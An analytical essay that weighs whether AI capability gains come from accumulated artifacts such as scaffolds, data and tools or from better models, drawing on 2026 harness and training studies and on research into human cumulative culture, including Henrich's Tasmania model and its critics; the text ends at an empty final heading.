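Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning comes later and teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

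According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The blog attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training (the stages after pretraining) and the move to reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a base model's loss doesn't capture. He used each base model's loss and the finished model's release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress that loss doesn't capture was therefore about 52% as fast as total progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result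 hardly changed when loss was measured on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection about code-heavy training. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

In 2026, the mismatch at OpenAI reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports no matching change in either ECI or METR's own capability index. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores earlier, when loss was nearly flat.

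None of this counts much against the model view, because reinforcement learning changes the weights too. But reasoning models also use more run-time computation on each answer, which accounts for part of their advantage.

### Whether better models are really accumulated artifacts

Defenders of the artifact view can reply that developers build better models out of accumulated data, code and research tools. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. With compute held fixed, newer data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Research tools have improved as well. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In an analysis of that report in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that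 coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic can do.

The reply is correct about where models come from, but it risks making the artifact view untestable. A defender of the model view could just as easily credit every artifact to the mind that made it. In Kwa's example, the coding agent is a research tool with a model inside it, so either side could claim credit for its work.

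It would still be defensible to make the narrower claim that, for a given amount of compute, models improve mainly because the stock of data and code grows. That claim could turn out to be false. Patel and Han's results support the part about data, at least for small models and fairly easy tests. They can't show whether artifacts or better models drive capability growth, because training recipes are also artifacts.

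Accepting even the narrower claim means giving up much of Chollet's original argument that better brains would make no qualitative difference to a process driven by external tools. A library doesn't change the brain a child is born with, but AI developers use accumulated artifacts to build the model itself. If that is mostly how artifacts raise capability, then capability grows mainly through better models, and adding more tools to a frozen model would not replace the next training run.

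OpenAI's loss record fits this weaker version. Public code and published research kept growing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the company's base models barely improved at predicting code. If gw is right, OpenAI's own unused research was growing too, and it lowered the loss only after a successful training run put it into the weights.

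## The case that artifacts and models improve each other

If OpenAI's unused research became useful only once a training run had put it into the weights, neither the research nor the training was enough alone. According to the feedback view, this is half of a loop in which artifacts improve models and better models produce better artifacts.

*Co-Harness* (2026) describes a method for training agents in which the scaffold and the model improve each other. A better scaffold lets a model produce cleaner records of its work, those records train a stronger model, and the stronger model runs into limits of the scaffold that hadn't mattered before. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, sums up the history of coding agents as "train -> absorb -> shed -> repeat". Developers train a model inside a scaffold, the model takes over some of the scaffold's work, and developers delete the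 parts of the scaffold that the model no longer needs. Biologists describe a similar loop in humans, called gene–culture coevolution, in which culture changes which genes spread and genes change what people can learn.

On this view, the question of whether artifacts or models drive growth may have no general answer. Suppose a new tool lets an agent solve problems it couldn't solve before, a developer trains the next model on the solutions, and that model writes a better tool. Researchers can still measure how much the tool and the model each contribute at a given point by changing one and holding the other fixed. But the result may not hold after the next round, and it leaves out how the earlier tool helped produce the model.

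### How the loop works

An agent leaves a record of each attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Developers can train the model on the records of successful attempts. Tian, Hu and colleagues did this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), using two small Qwen models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights and a travel-planning test scored from 0 to 1. A larger model, Kimi K3, first rewrote the agents' scaffold over several rounds. The researchers then collected 8 or 12 attempts per task in the improved scaffold, kept at most the best three, and trained each model on fewer than 100 records.

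They tested the trained models in the original scaffold, on tasks they had not used in either step. The smaller model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.290 and the larger model's from 0.323 to 0.454. As a control, they trained the larger model on the same records with the outputs shuffled between samples. It did much worse than before training, so the gain came from what the records contained.

A better scaffold can also give reinforcement learning more tasks to learn from. In a common form of this training, a model attempts each task several times, and the training makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes training a customer-service agent with rules that its own base model wrote after studying failed conversations.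 In the first round of airline training, the new rules cut the number of practice tasks that the agent failed in all four tries from 71 to 42. In the other three rounds of training, the number didn't fall.

Some developers run reinforcement learning inside the scaffold that their customers will use. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for a pair of coding models, and notes that any change to the product's scaffold also changes the training. A model trained this way learns to do the task and to operate a particular interface.

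Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated these two skills. They taught a small model the tasks by training it on successful records from other scaffolds, and taught it the interface by training it on exercises in the target scaffold whose instructions gave the solution. On a test of calling software functions over several turns, the model scored 8.5% after training on the task records alone, 32.5% after the interface exercises alone, and 58.8% after both. What a model learns in one scaffold can thus be of little use in another until it learns the new interface. Training on records from a single scaffold sometimes reduced performance in others to nearly zero, but reinforcement learning in a single scaffold did not.

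Training on records can also improve a model's weights very little. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained a model on attempts from four scaffolds, using two ways of comparing rewards. The average gains in those scaffolds were 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points, while the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.13 points. They found no significant gain in a fifth scaffold not used in training. Their model solved fewer than one task in ten even in the best scaffold, so it had few successes to learn from.

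Distillation usually transfers ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, which lets weaker models catch up but doesn't by itself improve the best model. It can improve the best model if the teacher is that same model with a good scaffold, because the scaffolded model outperforms the model alone.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, distilled a specialised scaffold into a 9-billion-weight model. A second agent read the scaffold's guidance and corrected the model's actions before they ran. The researchers then trained the model on the corrected records and removed the specialised scaffold and the second agent. Average success across spreadsheet work, app use and chemistry was 23.3% for the original model, 41.7% with the specialised scaffold, and 44.3% for the trained model without it. In a separate comparison, training on scaffold-guided corrections led to 30% success, while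 training on other material, including a stronger model's own solutions, led to between 3% and 15%. A possible reason, given in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), is that imitating a stronger model can disrupt the fit between a model's way of working and a scaffold tuned to it.

Artifacts and models improve each other when models produce the tools, tests and training environments for later models. A training environment is a set of tasks with a place to attempt them and an automatic check on the result. For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that, without using a language model, turned the written policies of an airline and a shop into 2,200 tasks with known answers.

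Models do write tools for training, however. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol study a small coding model's attempts during training and write tools to fix recurring problems. When the small model began to run fewer tests on its code midway through training, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a tool to run the relevant tests automatically. The small model averaged 44.9% on three coding benchmarks with tools that were updated during the second half of training, and 41.9% when the researchers kept the tools from the first half. Both versions started the second half with the same weights and tools, so the difference in scores is good evidence that the most useful tools change as the model learns.

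The evidence from the leading companies is about speed. The Decoder reports an internal Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times a year later. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. But the test covers one narrow task, and making training code 52 times faster doesn't speed up a whole research programme by the same amount. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and train its own successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

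Most of these experiments also depend on a stronger model from outside the loop, such as Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues used the same 12-billion-parameter model to serve customers, diagnose failures and learn from them, but people still designed the procedure and the checks. The experiments test individual steps of the loop, and none shows a loop that runs without people.

### What happens to an absorbed technique

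Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case of absorption. In 2022, according to McAteer, prompting was the only way to make a language model reason through a problem. That year, a method called STaR began to move the habit into the weights. The model writes out solutions, and developers keep those that reach the right answer and train the model on them. In Zhuang's tests (*The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, 2025), STaR raised a small Qwen model's average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 37.0% to 41.2%.

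Reinforcement learning took this much further, and in late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, which gives an idea of the gain, though part of it comes from extra run-time computation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

Prompts that ask a model to write out its steps produced some of the solutions from which later models learned to reason. Reasoning models now write out their steps anyway, so such a prompt adds little. A test on a current model might find no effect, which would be accurate about the prompt's value today but would not show how much it contributed to growth. Measuring an artifact's effect at one date can therefore miss its contribution, because training has already built that contribution into the model.

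Comparisons between 2022 and 2024 also reflect many other changes, but Tian and colleagues measured absorption under controlled conditions. Before training, the improved scaffold raised the 9-billion-weight model's score by 0.119. After the model was trained on records from that scaffold, the scaffold added nothing. For the 4-billion-weight model, the scaffold's benefit fell only from 0.133 to 0.089.

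On a second test, which involved using websites, the best scaffold change gave the model the last two pages instead of one. Training on the resulting records didn't reproduce the gain from that change. Tian and colleagues suggest that training can absorb changes in a model's behavior but not in its input.

Other results fit this explanation. Without its added rules, Zhang and colleagues' trained airline agent failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it didn't open the document containing the baggage allowance. The rules had supplied the allowance formula during training, so the model had never needed to learn it. Tang and colleagues gave their coding model written advice as well as tools. The model kept the benefit of the advice after they removed it, but its score fell by up to 7.7 points when they removed the tools.

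Models in commercial agents have also absorbed part of the scaffold's job. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as the company's first trained to keep working after Codex has shortened its history several times, though Codex still decides when to shorten it. McAteer also reports that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions. If this pattern continues, scaffolds will lose their instructions about how to work but keep their private information, tools and permissions.

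### The Ratchet Effect in Silico

Zhuang built POLIS, a small-scale version of the whole loop, modelled on human cumulative culture. It contains four different models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights. Each round has the following steps.

1. A generator produces problems close to the models' current level of ability.
2. Each model proposes solutions independently.
3. The other models check each solution, and POLIS discards it unless all of them accept it.
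4. The models rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory.
5. After 1,024 accepted solutions have accumulated, POLIS updates every model's weights by training on the memory.

The models' average scores on the four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5% |
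| Full POLIS system | 54.8% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |
| Without weight updates | 45.5% |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without the problem generator | 52.8% |

Without peer checking to filter what accumulated, the models ended up worse than they started, presumably because they learned from each other's mistakes. With the weights frozen, the system gained 4 points over the original models. It gained about 8 with weight updates but no shared memory, and about 13 with both weight updates and shared memory. In this experiment, the artifacts had most of their effect through training.

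The weakest models may have copied stronger ones, which would make part of the gain ordinary distillation, but copying can't easily explain why the strongest model also gained 8.8 points. The choice of mathematics is a more serious limitation. Zhuang chose it because its answers are clearly right or wrong, and four small models may be much worse at judging each other's work in fields where answers are less clear. The paper also gives one model's average final score as 47.4%, but the four scores it reports for that model average 48.6%.

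### Improving both at once

If artifacts and models improve each other, improving both should work better than improving either alone. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about documents (OfficeQA) and on office tasks (AutomationBench) by improving an agent's scaffold, its weights, or both in alternation. Two other papers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, instead combined finished scaffolds with finished weights. The table shows the gains over each starting agent in points, with Tian and colleagues' scores converted to a scale of 100.

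| Experiment | Scaffold only | Weights only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, OfficeQA | 3.2 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Qi and colleagues, AutomationBench | 11.4 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 24.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, retail | 4.8 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, airline | 12.5 | 6.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Tian and colleagues, smaller model | 13.3 | 12.6 | 25.9 | 21.5 |
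| Tian and colleagues, larger model | 11.9 | 13.1 | 25.0 | 12.6 |

In five of the six cases, improving both artifacts and weights beat improving either alone, but the two gains did not combine in a consistent way. On OfficeQA, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains, while for Tian and colleagues' larger model, a better scaffold and better weights were substitutes. These are small models and some of the differences are within noise, but the results suggest that the balance between artifacts and weights depends on the model and the task.

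Progress is also not steady. Of the 44 scaffold changes that Qi and colleagues' system proposed, 17 made the current model worse. When the researchers adopted changes without testing them first, final scores were 4.6 and 7.0 points lower. Even with testing, the OfficeQA agent's score on the questions used to guide its development peaked at 60.4% and ended at 47.2%, because weight updates could undo earlier progress.

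Gundlach and colleagues conjecture that AI companies gain from tuning a model and a scaffold to each other. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to Claude's strengths. Outside developers can't easily copy this because they can't train the model. Claude Code did exceptionally well in their data, but Gundlach and colleagues say their analysis can neither demonstrate nor rule out such a benefit.

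Some later comparisons count against the conjecture. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports tests by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, a rival company's coding tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. So a maker's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. Joint tuning could still help, because Cursor might be better for those tasks with any model. A proper test would take a model from before and after its training in Claude Code, and run both versions in Claude Code and in a rival scaffold. If joint tuning works, the training should raise scores more in Claude Code.

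### Whether the view predicts anything

The main objection to the feedback view is that it fits any evidence, so it can't predict how much of a gain will come from artifacts and how much from models. If most of a gain comes from scaffolds, its defenders can say that artifacts were ahead in that round, and if most comes from weights, they can say that models were ahead.

To be testable, the view that artifacts and models improve each other must predict what happens when researchers cut one of the links between them. For example, if they freeze the model and keep improving the scaffold, progress should level off, then resume when they train the model again. *HarnessX* (2026) reports this pattern. Scaffold improvements alone stalled at about 37% on one benchmark and 49% on another, and adding reinforcement learning raised the peaks to 41.7% and 54.0%. But the combined version also received extra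 training, so a fair test would give both versions the same total budget.

If this view is right, tools will also lose some of their advantage as the model changes, unless someone updates them. Tang and colleagues gained 3 points by updating the tools midway, which supports this. They also gave an ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline twice as many training attempts, and it still finished 9.6 points behind the full system. That comparison leaves out the resources used to write the tools with GPT-5.6 Sol and to test them.

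A more demanding prediction is that gains should continue round after round, because each better model makes new artifacts possible. Zhang and colleagues' agent improved with all eight accepted updates, but they stopped after two rounds, too few to distinguish a lasting loop from a few one-off improvements. If gains soon disappeared even when both the scaffold and the weights could change, something else, such as compute or new human data, would have to explain long-run growth.

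The most direct test, though expensive, would be for a company to have two teams each train a successor model with the same compute. One team would get all the code, tools and data that earlier models had produced, and the other would get only what people had made. If the two successors were equally capable, the feedback from models to artifacts would be contributing little to capability growth.

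## What research on human cultural evolution shows

The artifact view is based on an account of human history in which people became capable by accumulating tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same. This account contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that inherited knowledge explains most of what people can do at any given time. The second is that human abilities grew because this knowledge accumulated, not because brains improved.

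### The ratchet and copying fidelity

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a device that turns forward but can't slip back. The ratchet effect needs both invention and copying. In Tomasello's view, many animals invent things, but they rarely copy each other well enough to keep what they invent.

Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland examined this idea with a mathematical model in 2012. Copying fidelity is the chance that a skill passes intact from one individual to the next. They found that small increases in it could start cumulative culture, while the rate of entirely new inventions made little difference. A short calculation shows why. If each act of copying succeeds with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average

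1 / (1 − p)

steps, counting the one that fails. That is 10 steps at a fidelity of 90% and 20 steps at 95%. The increase looks small, but it halves the failure rate and so doubles the expected length of the chain. People then have twice as long to improve the skill or combine it with another. The calculation assumes a single learner at each step. When several people learn the same skill, it can survive one person's failure.

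Copying can become more accurate without a better brain. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) attributes chimpanzees' poor copying mainly to their social hierarchies, which give them few chances to watch skilled individuals closely. Young chimpanzees do imitate their mothers when the mothers tolerate close watching, for example by treating rocks as infants. Hunter-gatherer children spend much of their time with unrelated people of different ages and can watch them closely. If this explanation is right, a change in social life could have made copying more accurate before any change in the brain.

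### Lost explorers and the collective brain

In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Henrich (2023) uses the example of lost explorers to show how much people depend on inherited knowledge. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the forests of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they failed to make another. They poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals, and most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others. The Cuna had prospered in the same forest for centuries or longer.

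The two groups had the same kind of brain but very different knowledge, so the story is good evidence about ability at one point in time. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it went badly. It also doesn't explain how the Cuna came to know so much.

One answer to that question is the collective brain. According to Henrich, improvements come mostly from mistakes, lucky insights and chance combinations of existing ideas. A larger population produces more of these, and a well-connected one spreads them further. Henrich points out that several people have often made the same breakthrough at about the same time, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating, although it doesn't show that just anyone could have combined them.

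Population size also affects how much a society forgets. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009) that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a technology by chance. Better technology can then support more people, who invent more. Connections between groups may matter as much as their size. In the mathematical model in *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017), separate populations develop their own inventions, and migrants combine these into new ones that neither population had. Humans have an unusual number of such connections. Migliano and Vinicius report that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools during his life, while a male hunter-gatherer may see more than 300.

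### Apes and young children

Chimpanzees have tool traditions too, but these have never grown into anything like human technology. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues looked for an explanation by giving the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or working out how a tool produces an effect. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze or understanding what another individual is trying to do.

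The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did much better than either kind of ape on the social tests. At that age, human children are far better than chimpanzees at learning from others, but they don't seem to be generally cleverer.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the children had already spent two years among people who taught and talked to them, and children may find it easier than apes do to learn from a human experimenter. The children's brains also had many years left to develop, so the result doesn't show that human adults and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical problems. Still, it counts against a strong version of the artifact view, since humans accumulate culture partly because their brains are unusually good at acquiring it.

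### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, developed a mathematical model of the collective brain to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit was so small. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised ones.

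Excavations suggest that the Tasmanians lost technology they once had. At Rocky Cape, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record. Climate is a poor explanation, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder climate, ate similar food and had a much larger toolkit. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make.

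The model follows the average level of one skill in a population of N learners.

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Copies are usually worse than the original. The most common result is a skill level that is lower by an amount a, the copying loss.
3. Results vary, and b measures their spread. A few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment.
4. Skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its mean is 0.577b above its peak.
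5. If the peak of the current population is at m, the average person is at m + 0.577b. The expected level of the best of N people is m + b(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expert is therefore ahead of the average by b ln N.
6. The average learner ends up at −a + 0.577b relative to the expert.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the expert's lead plus the average result of copying:

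b ln N − a + 0.577b = −a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even population:

N = e^(a/b − 0.577).

If a/b is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and the break-even population is about 616. In a larger population, the expert is far enough ahead of the average to make up for what learners lose in copying. In a smaller one, the average falls every generation. Someone may still rediscover a better method, but later learners lose it again. Henrich expects the decline to stop when people fall back on simpler techniques that their population can sustain, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

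The same fall in population can therefore affect two skills in opposite ways. The table shows the change per generation, in units of b, for an easier and a harder skill.

| Skill | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy (a/b = 7) | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| Harder to copy (a/b = 8) | +0.87 | −0.52 |

This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly during the period when bone tools disappeared.

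The model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so it shows how technology could decline without any change in brains. But brains still matter in the model, because both a and b depend partly on how well people learn. Reducing a/b from 7 to 6 lowers the break-even population from 616 to 227, so a modest improvement in learning has the same effect as making the population 2.7 times larger. Henrich had no measurements of a or b for real tools, so the figure of 616 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how many people Tasmania needed.

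### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. They argue that in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. If everyone learned only from a parent, population size would make no difference. People can also make up for the loss of an expert by practising more. A community whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 might keep using them, eat other food or trade, whereas in the model it would switch to something simpler.

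In their reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill becomes

p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)].

With p at 0.1, skills improve or decline a tenth as fast, but the break-even population stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero, which seems unlikely. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, also learn from great hunters and respected shamans. The formula is a good answer to the objection about parents, but it has no term for extra practice.

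The objections to the Tasmanian evidence are harder to dismiss. Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only type of artifact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which took more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes among the harder crafts, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled through the water as they swam. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little depended on this one example. That may be true of the theory, but the objections make Tasmania weak evidence for the model it inspired.

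Comparisons across societies give mixed evidence on whether population size affects toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two supported population size. Four found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. The result seems to depend on the type of society. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk predicted toolkits better than population density did.

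Henrich and colleagues explain the negative results by arguing that their theory concerns the number of people who share information, and that a census of one group misses everyone its members learn from elsewhere. This is reasonable, since hunter-gatherers often have wide contacts, but unless researchers measure those contacts, the same argument could explain away any negative result. Specialization could instead explain the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice at a single craft, and neither supportive study controlled for this.

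### Improvement without understanding

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who learns from whom. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of one such experiment, from Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg. In the experiment, a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes rolls down a one-metre track. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an unbalanced wheel can start faster.

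In the Lille version, published in 2019, 14 chains of five students tried to make the wheel faster. Each student had five attempts and, except for the first in the chain, could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. To test their understanding, the students then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. From the first student to the fifth, average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, out of a maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, with average test scores slipping slightly from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten.

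In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory for the next person, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most inherited theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because the theory narrowed what they tried.

Researchers who stress technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, dispute the conclusion. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding rose along with speed when the Lyon team used a longer test without a "no difference" option. In Gothenburg, Högberg and colleagues tested 90 people in 18 chains. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to wheel speed, but people with faster wheels wrote better theories. The researchers conclude that the test was flawed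 because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. However, the link between speed and theories could run in either direction, since a fast wheel also gives its builder more to explain.

The wheels improved in all three experiments, and the process involved more thought than blind trial and error. Even in Lille, the students tended to choose sensible arrangements of the weights, which saved them from testing thousands of useless ones. The results support the claim that a technology can improve without anyone having an accurate theory of it, but not the claim that intelligence is unnecessary.

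The same is true outside the laboratory. Henrich describes traditional cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra, but the cooks told interviewers that adding it was only a custom. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, however, that when materials run out or the environment changes, people will often need to know why a technique worked before they can adapt it. The wheel experiments couldn't test this because the wheel never changed.

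### Experiments on group size and teaching

Laboratory results on group size support the collective brain hypothesis more than comparisons between societies do. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* and report that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partially connected groups. They also ran an experiment in which 570 people combined simple items into tools and used the tools to make virtual totem poles. Some worked alone, some in groups of two or four, and others in 53 chains of four, where each person after the first inherited the previous person's record of discoveries. Scores rose from one person to the next in the chains, and larger groups scored higher than smaller ones.

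Chains of people are hard to compare fairly with people working alone. A chain of four people who each have 25 minutes uses 100 minutes. A lone participant with 25 minutes has much less time, but one with 100 minutes gets more practice than anyone in the chain and may lose interest. Derex and colleagues therefore had some participants return alone for four separate sessions. They also think that no short experiment can show that a product of culture is beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. The experiments show that improvements can accumulate as people build on each other's work, but they provide much less evidence about how far this can go.

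Teaching seems to matter most when a product doesn't reveal how to make it. The review by Derex and colleagues links teaching and language to faster accumulation, but in basket-making experiments, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) found teaching useful but not essential. People can often work out how a basket was made by looking at it. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, report that seeing the finished product was also enough for paper planes, but not for stone tools or a virtual fishing net. Adults in these experiments also already have years of experience with baskets and paper planes, so a finished example may only remind them of what they know.

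### Accumulation in other animals

If other animals also accumulate culture, accumulation alone can't explain what is special about humans. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), Claidière, Smith and colleagues set up chains of baboons. Each baboon saw a grid of 16 squares on a touch screen, with four squares red for less than half a second, and then had to touch those four. The pattern it touched, including any mistakes, became the target for the next baboon. The researchers ran six chains and analysed 12 generations of each.

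The odds of success rose by about 16% per generation. The patterns also became more regular, with the four squares more often forming a single shape, and each chain developed its own mixture of shapes. Researchers had found these features in similar chains of people.

The patterns had become easier to remember. The baboons' memories hadn't improved, since their success on new random patterns fell slightly over the same period. A computer stored each response and passed it on, so the baboons never watched each other's answers. The experiment shows that repeated copying can produce order without human minds, but the researchers supplied the faithful transmission that baboons might lack in the wild.

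Reindl and Tennie distinguish two kinds of ratchet effect. In a subtractive one, a group gradually drops useless steps until it reaches an efficient method that an individual could have found alone. In an additive one, improvements build up beyond what any individual could achieve. Reindl and Tennie see clear evidence of the subtractive kind in animals, but only untested candidates for the additive kind, such as the brush-tipped tool that some chimpanzees use.

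Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman go further in a 2024 paper, arguing that human culture is "uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative". In their view, other species also accumulate changes and copy faithfully, but the traditions of those species can vary only within narrow limits. They see no obvious limit of this kind on human culture, because people can combine almost any idea with any other. They look for the cause in human cognition. If they are right, accumulation is common in nature, and humans are unusual in having minds that can keep using it for something new. Brains would then be a larger part of the explanation than they are in the ratchet account.

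### Gene–culture coevolution

The claim that brains stayed much the same is reasonable for the past 10,000 years but wrong for human evolution as a whole. Over the past two to three million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size while their technology also changed. Migliano and Vinicius date the earliest stone tools to 3.3 million years ago, the first handaxes to 1.76 million years ago, and the spread of tools with handles to about 300,000 years ago. Anyone who credits culture alone for these advances has to explain why brains grew too.

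According to the theory of gene–culture coevolution, once a group has useful knowledge, individuals who learn it more easily are more likely to survive and have children. Genes that help with learning then spread, and better learners can keep and add to a larger body of knowledge, which makes learning more valuable. Henrich argues that this loop drove the rapid growth of the human brain, because people needed to acquire, store and pass on ever more information. On this account, a change in ecological conditions started the process, and no special mutation had to come first.

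Culture's effects on the rest of the body are clearer. Henrich attributes humans' small stomachs, short colons and weak jaws to cooking, which does part of the work of digestion. Water containers and knowledge of tracking made long hunts possible, which favoured bodies suited to long-distance running. These examples make it plausible that culture also changed the brain, but they don't show how much of the brain's growth it caused. Larger brains could have evolved first for another reason and made more culture possible.

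Technology began to change much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, but the timing doesn't settle why. One hypothesis is that brains gained a new ability, such as better working memory. *The acheulean handaxe* argues that such a change around 100,000 years ago can't explain why many signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa, vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned. An ability that depended on genes should have lasted through that gap.

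Losses of this kind fit a population explanation better. Henrich suggests that population and social contact, rather than genes for intelligence, may explain why modern humans had better technology than Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large. But Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that African populations were shrinking when more complex technology appeared there. Fogarty (2017) used a mathematical model and simulations to argue that researchers must work out how genes and culture affected each other to understand this period.

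### What the evidence supports about brains and artifacts

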